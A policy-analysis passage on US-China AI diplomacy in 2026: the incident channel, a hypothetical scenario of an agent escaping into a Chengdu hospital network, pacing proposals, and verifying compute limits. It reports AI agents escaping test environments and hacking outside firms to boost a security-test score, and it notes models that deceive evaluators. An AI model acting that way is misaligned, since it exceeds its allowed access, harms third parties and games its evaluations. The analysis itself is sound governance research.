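The May reactions that Concordia AI collected in aisafetychina include more specific conditions. Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, said China would not accept "being folded passively" into American rules for assessing risk. She wants the two sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, and to stop using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would build on the 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons by bringing in Britain, France and Russia. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he would have China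 and the United States agree on more detailed red lines.

Experts also differ in how urgent they think loss of control is. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to China's Ministry of State Security, warned in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective response. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official AI talks to resume. Both spoke before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they were not reacting to it.

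Most of the evidence that Chinese officials consider loss of control remote comes from people outside their government, including Chan, the Americans who went to Geneva, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group. Lu writes in DigiChina that decision-makers gave the safety of the underlying models a low priority while those models lagged behind American ones, and that they thought regulating applications was enough.

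Concordia AI says these experts contribute to the Chinese debate but do not represent official policy. It works on AI safety, so it may be more likely to notice people who share its concerns.

### Whether the official view of risk has changed since 2024

Official speeches have changed the most. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina that Xi's July address contains his first known warning about loss of control of AI specifically. He had used the term in a closed session of the party leadership in January, but about future technologies in general. Global Times reported that in Shenzhen in November, Xi again told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

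Arcesati doubts that Xi necessarily means what Western safety researchers mean. Like Kimmel, she notes that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that interpreted human control as including the preservation of people's judgement and power in general. Lu suggests another motive, that a country seeking to lead on AI has to show it shares other countries' concerns. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the foreign ministry replied with its remark about fearmongering.

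Beijing voiced some concerns about AI before the Geneva talks. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, as Lonergan notes. It presumably recognized without American prompting that AI could be dangerous in a crisis.

Policy documents are more specific than the speeches. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Chinese officials reportedly dismissed such dangers as academic in 2024. Under the framework, developers should also check safety during training. Because it is guidance, the framework shows that Chinese technical officials recognise these risks, but not how much the leadership would give up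 to reduce them.

Beijing's alarm about Mythos is harder to interpret. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Chinese officials fear someone could use the model as a weapon against China. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* compares Mythos to earlier shocks that pushed governments into agreements, such as the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents. But Chernobyl did not involve the deliberate attack that Chinese officials fear.

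That fear could lead Beijing to seek an agreement or to build a similar weapon. One expert comment in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) describes Chinese concern about the country's cyber defences and a new urgency to develop offensive capabilities. In terms of the earlier game, Mythos may have raised Beijing's estimate of what it would lose by falling behind more than its estimate of what both countries would lose in a disaster.

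The choice of negotiators has changed the least. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised both governments to pair senior officials with real technical experts, which they had failed to do in Geneva. In July Chinese officials were still asking for clarity on the agenda, partly to decide whom to send.

Beijing then gave the job to He Lifeng, who is far more senior than Yang Tao but deals with Washington mainly on trade. Xinhua's report on the New York trade talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one sentence at the end and named no Chinese AI specialist. But Beijing probably chose He Lifeng because Washington had chosen Bessent, so his appointment is weak evidence of how Beijing sees the risks.

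## The case for narrow agreements, and the incident channel of 2026

Many people who favour talks accept most of what the sceptics say about competition. Two of them are Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, and Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment. Their essay *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), published two days before Bessent and He met in New York, argues that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. Others who start from the same premise have worked out in some detail what rivals could discuss and what they should keep to themselves.

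### What to put on the agenda and what to keep off it

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) propose that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers in a model, but not what they find. Officials and scientists could compare how they set up red teams, groups that attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses, and how they use other AI models to do part of the work. They could also discuss how to study biological risk safely. In one kind of study, people with different levels of training attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one, some with a model's help and some with only the published literature. The two countries could agree on such a design without exchanging sensitive biology or the prompts that made a model helpful.

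Knight and Singer apply a similar rule to safeguards. They would put tools that operate outside a model on the agenda, such as content filters and limits on what an agent may do, and leave out anything that requires access to the model's inner workings.

The line between method and content is less firm than narrow agreements need it to be, because a better way of finding weaknesses in a country's own models also finds them in its rival's. Filters around an open-weight model also do little, because users can run the model without them. The safeguards that are easiest to discuss would therefore do the least for many of the Chinese models that worry US officials.

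Knight and Singer cite a precedent from 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him and brought its rules closer to Western ones. The case shows that China will tighten its rules on a dangerous technology under foreign pressure. But editing babies' genes offered China no military or commercial lead, so it gave up much less by tightening those rules than it would by holding back an AI developer.

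In his own essay, published on the eve of the Beijing summit in May, Singer wrote that he would reject any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and that he considers a general détente in AI neither realistic nor desirable. He wants American officials to prepare with the developers, who can tell them which details would give away trade secrets, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

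Some former officials value the talks mainly for what Washington could learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu wants to hear where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and what has worked and failed. She did not name any topic she would keep off the agenda. She also said that without talks the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say very little.

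Bessent presented the administration's agenda on 10 November 2026 at a dinner in New York for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke there. Bessent named three subjects: how to test advanced models before release, how to keep human judgement in command of them, and a direct channel for serious incidents. He said one purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. In May he had described something narrower, a protocol on best practices to keep models away from non-state actors, as MacCarthy and Schonander noted. By November the agenda had grown to cover dangers posed by the two countries' own models.

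Bessent kept the competition itself off the agenda. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and no agreement on his three subjects would limit what a developer may build.

### What the two governments agreed in September

The incident channel is the best test of this approach because it is the most specific thing the two governments have agreed to create. Each government published its own version of the agreement after the Washington summit, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both.

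The American and Chinese texts are almost identical apart from their names for the technology. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and commit the two countries to a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by" November 2026, while Beijing wrote "in" November.

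These differences are small compared with what both texts leave out. Neither defines an incident, names an office that would send or receive a warning, or sets a date for the channel to open. The only deadline is for the next session of the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

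The details may have been missing because the negotiators ran out of time. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that people involved on the Chinese side said time had been very tight in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

### Whether the November session met

The Korea Times understood the White House's deadline to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. That meeting lasted about an hour, and the presidents also had Taiwan, trade and Iran to discuss. It doesn't seem to have counted as the next session of the dialogue. Five days later, on 24 November, a caption in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, accompanying an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the dialogue as due that month.

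The two governments had confirmed the session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Officials were preparing it as part of the trade consultations and had discussed the agenda and participants several times. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day and, if so, what they agreed.

The public results of November therefore came from the presidents. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

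Trade moved faster. The two presidents had agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent and He had discussed both subjects in New York in September, so the lack of a forum can't explain the difference. Tariff cuts on an agreed value of goods are easier to negotiate than a definition of a dangerous AI incident.

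### What a working channel would need

A working channel needs at least six things. By late November 2026 the two governments had announced none of them, although existing rules in China and some American states would partly supply one, a duty on companies to report.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes a definition of an incident. It would cover a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands. The event must also endanger life or property so badly that it requires an urgent, large-scale response. An agent that disables a power station would qualify, but a medical chatbot whose advice slowly gets worse would not. Elmgren and Koh would handle hostile acts by either government through other channels. Stephen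 Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. A crash can ruin people without damaging any property in the ordinary sense, so the negotiators would have to decide whether to include it.

Even with a definition, officials need a threshold for how serious an incident must be before they report it. Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission, whereas Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. If an agent entered a foreign company's server for ten minutes and took nothing, officials would report it under Triolo's trigger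 but not under Chan's. A low threshold would give the staff regular practice, but each alert would embarrass a company and might reveal something about its model. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers, and Yuyuan Tantian also wants the two countries to begin by classifying and grading risks.

**Companies need a duty to report incidents to their own government**, because officials can't warn another country about something they haven't heard of. Elmgren and Koh follow the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in distinguishing such reporting from ordinary information sharing. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, while an incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority. California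 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including stolen models and loss of control, and New York gives them about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. China also requires rapid reports of serious incidents. But the American reports go to state authorities, while the federal government would be responsible for a channel to Beijing. According to OODA Loop's *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, Washington is also setting up a group in which AI developers and essential services share software weaknesses that AI has found. The group could help hospitals and power companies repair their systems, but it doesn't require developers to report an escaped agent.

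The incident channel needs named staff at each end. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. The department already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, which exchanges notifications with Moscow. In Beijing they would pair the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration. But the Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team lead the dialogue, so the two governments would first have to hand the channel to those agencies or build up technical staff in their finance and trade offices. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to judge models, set thresholds and act on what they learn, the presidents' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process".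 Neither government had publicly named the staff by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent did not tell his audience in New York whether the channel was working.

Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on protecting sensitive information. The receiving side needs to know which systems an agent entered, when, and how to shut it out. But a report that explained exactly how the agent got in would also teach the other country how to do it. An American developer would want assurance that its report would not reach a Chinese competitor, and Beijing would want assurance that Washington would not use a Chinese report to justify new sanctions. The two governments have published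 no rule that provides these assurances.

The country that receives an alert has to know how soon to reply, whom to call and when to involve its leaders, but EconoTimes found nothing public about what would follow one. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach both presidents quickly. The Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian wants the two countries to settle what happens when one of them fails to report an incident, although nobody has explained who would decide whether a government had concealed one. The American researchers Elmgren and Koh ask for less, and would keep the channel voluntary, with no enforceable commitments.

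### An AI agent in a hospital network

In 2026 several AI agents left their test environments and entered outside computer systems without permission. Suppose an American developer is testing an agent that escapes and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital's admissions system fails, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. With a working incident channel between the two countries, the day might go as follows.

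1. At 02:00 the agent enters the network. Nobody in either country knows.
2. At 05:00 the developer's staff notice unusual traffic. They stop the agent and find the hospital's address in their records.
3. At 06:00 the developer reports to a federal duty officer, because American law requires it to do so within an hour of confirming an intrusion. No such federal rule exists today, so the company's lawyers might spend the morning deciding whom to tell.
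4. At 06:30 the duty officer checks the facts against the agreed definition and threshold. Patients are in danger, so the case is clear. If the agent had only read some files, the officer would need a graded scale to decide.
5. At 07:00 the officer sends a written notice to Beijing. It gives the time of entry, the systems affected, the internet addresses the agent used and the name of an engineer who can answer questions. It leaves out how the model works.
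6. By 08:00 the Chinese duty officer has acknowledged the notice and passed it to technical staff, who compare it with the hospital's own records and block the addresses elsewhere.
7. Over the next weeks specialists from both countries review what happened, and lawyers argue about who pays.

Without a channel, Chinese engineers might trace traffic from a disabled hospital to an American data centre by 06:00 and have no way of knowing whether the disruption was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' preview of Shenzhen, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A paper from CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre, also warns that a cyber incident involving AI could look like intentional escalation.

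A warning would make a deliberate attack seem less likely, but it wouldn't rule one out, because an attacker could send a warning too. Suppose Chinese officials think that 30 in 100 such intrusions would be deliberate. They expect Washington to send a warning after 80% of accidents, and to send a false one as cover in 40% of attacks. Out of 100 intrusions, 56 would then be accidents with a warning and 12 would be attacks with a warning. If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls from 30% to 12 in 68, or about 18%. The other 32 intrusions would come without a warning, and 18 of them would be attacks, so if no warning arrives, the chance rises to about 56%.

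A warning is worth much more if it comes before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would hardly ever give one then. If attackers did so 5% of the time, and Washington warned Beijing that early in half of all accidents, the warning would cut Beijing's suspicion to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show why requiring companies to report accidents to their own government quickly matters as much as the line to Beijing. However, once a channel exists, silence makes a government look guilty, even if the only reason for it is that a company was slow to report.

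The reverse case, in which a Chinese open-weight model disables a hospital in Ohio, is harder. The Chinese developer would have no record of who ran the model and no way to stop them, and that person could be in a third country. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents "involving its models", but Chinese officials might not know about this one until American officials called. The channel would still let Chinese officials deny involvement quickly and let the developer's engineers help explain how the model behaves. It would provide less reassurance, because there would be no Chinese records to compare with the hospital's.

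### Why China did not take the call in 2023

The main objection is that China has often left hotlines unanswered when the United States most wanted to use them. On 4 February 2023, for example, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon requested a call for Lloyd Austin over the Defense Telephone Link, and China did not take it. China's defence ministry later said that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for the two militaries to talk. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, thinks an AI hotline could also go unused if the incident were politically sensitive.

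According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on a separate hotline between the two capitals had also gone unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

China chose to refuse the conversation Washington wanted in 2023, so better equipment would not have solved the problem. A Chinese minister who took the call would have had to listen to an American complaint while his own government was complaining about the shooting.

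One country can send a written notice without the other agreeing to talk. If an American duty officer sends Beijing the addresses an agent used, Chinese engineers can act on them even if their minister won't speak to Washington. Elmgren and Koh would also make refusal less likely by housing the channel in civilian agencies, because military contacts are usually among the first that China cuts off. They would use the channel for routine exchanges, so that an emergency message reaches an office that already handles messages from the other country. They would not require 48 hours' notice before a call, as the Defense Telephone Link does, because an agent could get into many more networks in that time.

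In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren cite the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 as an encouraging precedent. Under the agreement, American and Chinese military officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. They propose a similar body for AI, which would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. But China cancelled the maritime meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and did not resume them until 2024, so the precedent shows that a dialogue can recover from a political crisis but not that it will keep working during one.

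The sender may also be unwilling to use the channel. In the 2023 case the receiving government would not listen, but the AI channel also depends on a government admitting, within hours, that one of its companies has damaged something in the other country. It has good reason to admit this if it fears retaliation for an attack it didn't make, but less if the victim may never find out where the agent came from. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that the mechanism doesn't require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. That seems right for setting up the channel, but using it would also take some confidence that the other side would treat a report as a warning rather than an admission of guilt.

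The channel would probably work best for a clear accident when relations are calm. During a confrontation over Taiwan, officials would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and also most reluctant to believe or answer the other side. A channel that worked only in calm periods could still limit the damage from an escaped agent, but it would do much less to prevent a war.

### Fewer accidents or less pressure

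Even a perfect incident channel would leave developers with most of their reasons to hurry. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, calls the mechanism an achievable confidence-building measure but expects little change in the competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. At the 20 November news conference where he announced joint guardrails, Trump also repeated his view that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its lead.

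Knight and Singer would not regard this as a failure, since they say reducing risk doesn't have to slow innovation. But the channel could indirectly affect the competition in opposite directions.

In the earlier example, L was the expected loss from a disaster caused by racing, and mutual restraint could hold only if L was greater than 1. A channel that limits the damage from accidents makes L smaller. If L were 1.2 and quick warnings reduced the damage by a quarter, L would fall to 0.9. Each government would then do better by racing even if the other held back, so the channel would make a race more likely, though less dangerous if it happened.

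Shared reports could also raise a government's estimate of L. In the example, Beijing put L at 0.5, too low to justify restraint. A year of detailed reports about agents escaping from tests might persuade Chinese officials that the true figure was closer to 2. This effect could easily be larger than the channel's effect on containing accidents, because the channel can help contain only those that somebody is able to stop, while officials may learn something from reports of small accidents about larger ones that nobody could stop.

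The duty to report at home could change a company's behaviour more directly. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $20 million in lost business and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%. If an incident costs the company $50 million, the testing saves it an average of $3 million and isn't worth the delay. If reports lead to lawsuits and lost customers that raise the cost of an incident to $500 million, the testing saves an average of $30 million and the company will want to do it. Bessent's idea of making developers liable for their agents would work the same way.

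The incident channel needs confidentiality because companies will report more readily if their reports stay secret. But a secret report does the company less harm, which gives it less reason to be careful. Governments could partly avoid this conflict by keeping technical details confidential while publishing the fact that an incident took place and the developer's name.

The other subjects on Bessent's list might eventually do more than the channel. If the two countries only compare ways of testing models, each developer can ignore what it hears. Abiri proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. A common requirement of, say, six weeks of outside testing would delay companies in both countries, but a careful developer would be under somewhat less pressure if its rivals at home and abroad had to wait too. Each government would also have to impose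 the rule on its own companies and have some way of knowing that the other had done the same, which is much more than the narrow agreements of 2026 require.

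## The case for a binding limit on the pace of development, and whether it could be verified

Even if both countries required six weeks of outside testing before release, a developer could use its new model internally from the day training ended. Supporters of a binding limit on the pace of development think this internal use is the greatest danger. It can drive recursive self-improvement, with each model helping to build the next faster than people can understand it. Governments would learn through an incident channel when something had gone wrong, but the channel would not give anyone more time to prevent it.

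On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American developers published an open letter on this danger, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including some senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers saw a real risk that progress would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and wrote that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

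The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this helped it attract signatures, since people can agree that there should be a way to slow down while disagreeing about when to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

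A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to improve their score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, and later said it might have to pace development so that society could adapt. His colleague Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as wanting governments to make international coordination a top priority.

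### What Amodei would ask of China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a plan with three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come strictly in that order. Amodei wants to give developers time to make their models safe, and evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training.

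The third step has four levels, which Aditya Sinha describes in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express). The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the highest is a full pause. Amodei lists the pause without recommending it, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

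In the November essay, Amodei also made the speed limit more specific. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model may help build its successor, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

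To illustrate such a wait with invented numbers, suppose a developer needs six months to build its next model with help from its old one, or four months with help from a newly finished one. If it has to wait three months before using the new model, it does half the work in that time and the other half in the next two months, finishing in five months instead of four. A 90-day wait therefore delays the next model by about 30 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about five.

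The wait delays research more as models become more useful to researchers. If the new model could cut the work from six months to one, the same 90-day wait would make it take three and a half months. The limit would therefore work as intended, slowing progress only slightly now and much more if AI research began to accelerate out of control.

Amodei would make the wait a legal requirement for American companies. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that he thinks they can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce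 the risk. If both estimates are right, the American lead is too short for a two-year delay and may be too short for a one-year delay, so he needs either a longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO wrote in September that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But he also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips, stopping smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

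Sinha thinks these aims conflict. He cites a preprint, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that models a race between two players. In one case, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. This matches the earlier example, in which Beijing would hold back only if its estimate of L, the expected loss from a disaster, were high enough. Sinha complains that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

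Peter Salib, a legal scholar, thinks pressure could help if the United States were willing to give it up in exchange for a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that China will never accept an agreement that makes it permanently second, so Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to obtain one that restrains both countries. McGuire would also use pressure, but he wants to keep the American lead it produces. A Chinese negotiator has little reason to sign an agreement if the pressure continues afterwards.

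A very large American lead could also be dangerous before the two countries sign an agreement. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage.

### Who would move first, and what they would limit

Other proposals differ from Amodei's in ways that affect verification.

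The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends preparing for a slowdown now and deciding later whether one is needed. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain slowing down would do more good than harm. If it became necessary, they would first define the point at which automated AI research poses severe risks. Developers that passed this point would have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing models. The slowdown would last as long as the risk did. The institute's full report also recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. This work could begin at the next session, because neither country would have to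 slow down to take part.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the two presidents limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. It assumes that self-improving AI will need an enormous amount of extra computing power, so even a crude limit would delay it significantly.

*America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, discusses whether the United States could slow down first, since no other country can produce a frontier model. This would work best if Chinese developers depended heavily on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. If they can make up six months through their own research, an American slowdown would only give them time to catch up.

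Any of these plans might reach a president during an emergency. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts no multiyear effort to build a bureaucracy that understands verification, so the president would have to use whatever existed at the time. A rough agreement might then allow time to develop better methods, but only if inspectors could already verify some part of it.

### What the other side could observe

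Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry has not agreed on what "paced" development means. It could refer to what models can do, to how much computing power developers use, or to how they divide that power between serving customers and building new systems. Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

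Inspectors could look for evidence in at least five places.

| What they observe | How they could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Sales records, factory inspections, a register of serial numbers | Smuggled chips, and chips made in secret |
| Data centres | Satellite pictures, declarations, visits | Small sites, and what the machines are doing |
| Power use | Grid records, meters, heat seen from above | Private generators, and training disguised as other work |
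| Training runs | Reports from the chips, developers' logs, inspectors on site | Runs on chips that nobody declared |
| Testing before release | Test records, interviews, repeat tests | Models that a developer uses only internally |

Requiring the two countries to declare every large data centre would make cheating easier to prove. Declarations alone are weak evidence, because a government can lie. But any large data centre left off the list would be a violation whatever its owner used it for, so inspectors would only have to show that it existed.

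Third countries would also have to take part, because a list that covered only machines in China would leave out the American chips that Chinese companies rent in South-East Asia.

It is much harder to tell what a data centre is doing. Sinha writes that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. That is true of satellite pictures, but instruments on the site could reveal more, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. However, an operator could run meaningless calculations to hide the difference. Developers also increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

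*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training, while the developer keeps a full record of the run. Inspectors would take snapshots from some of the chips and ask the developer to show which run produced them. They could then repeat a small part of that run to see whether the results match. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could assemble a large stock outside the scheme.

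*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale development. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheater would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but they note that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

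*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post in the newsletter Amodo, is more confident and cites verification's role in nuclear agreements. But its optimism is about what engineers could build. Chip records that could withstand tampering by a government are not available now, though satellite pictures, meters, declarations and human inspectors are.

Verifying a waiting period before a new model can help with research would depend mostly on human inspectors, because satellites can't show which model wrote a piece of research code. An evaluator inside the company could compare the date training ended with logs of what the model did afterward. Amodei likens such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sinha replies that bank examiners work for the supervising authority, whereas an AI company would choose and contract its own evaluators and keep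 a narrow power to redact their reports.

Beijing would have even more reason to doubt an American evaluator invited by an American company. It would probably want to send its own inspectors or agree on neutral ones, and Washington would want the same in China. But an inspector who can read enough to confirm that a model did no research may also learn how to build it. Baker and colleagues therefore emphasize methods that preserve confidentiality. For example, a device that reported only whether a run had exceeded a limit would be safer to admit than a foreign engineer.

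Rules on testing before release would be easier to check, since a release is public and the other country could test the released model itself. But the rules would do little about a model that a developer used to speed up its own research and never released.

### Catching a training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose the two governments ban any training run of more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can theoretically do about 10^15 operations per second. In practice it does about 4 × 10^14, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so a developer would need roughly 32,000 chips to reach 10^26 in that time.

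A site of that size would be hard to hide. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the run would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town.

But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. The table shows how the computing power needed for the banned run would fall if the gain continued. The last column assumes that the country owns the equivalent of a million H100s.

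| Time after the agreement | Operations for the same capability | Chips for 90 days | Power | Share of a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 3.2% |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 MW | 0.5% |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.3 MW | 0.1% |

After a year, a developer could comply with the rule and still build the model that the governments had meant to prevent. It would need only 5,400 chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. A slower gain would only delay this. If the gain were threefold a year, the developer would need about 10,700 chips after one year and 3,600 after two.

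The gains also make it hard to infer the size of a training run from the model's abilities. An American agency that saw a capable Chinese model might wrongly conclude that China had broken the limit.

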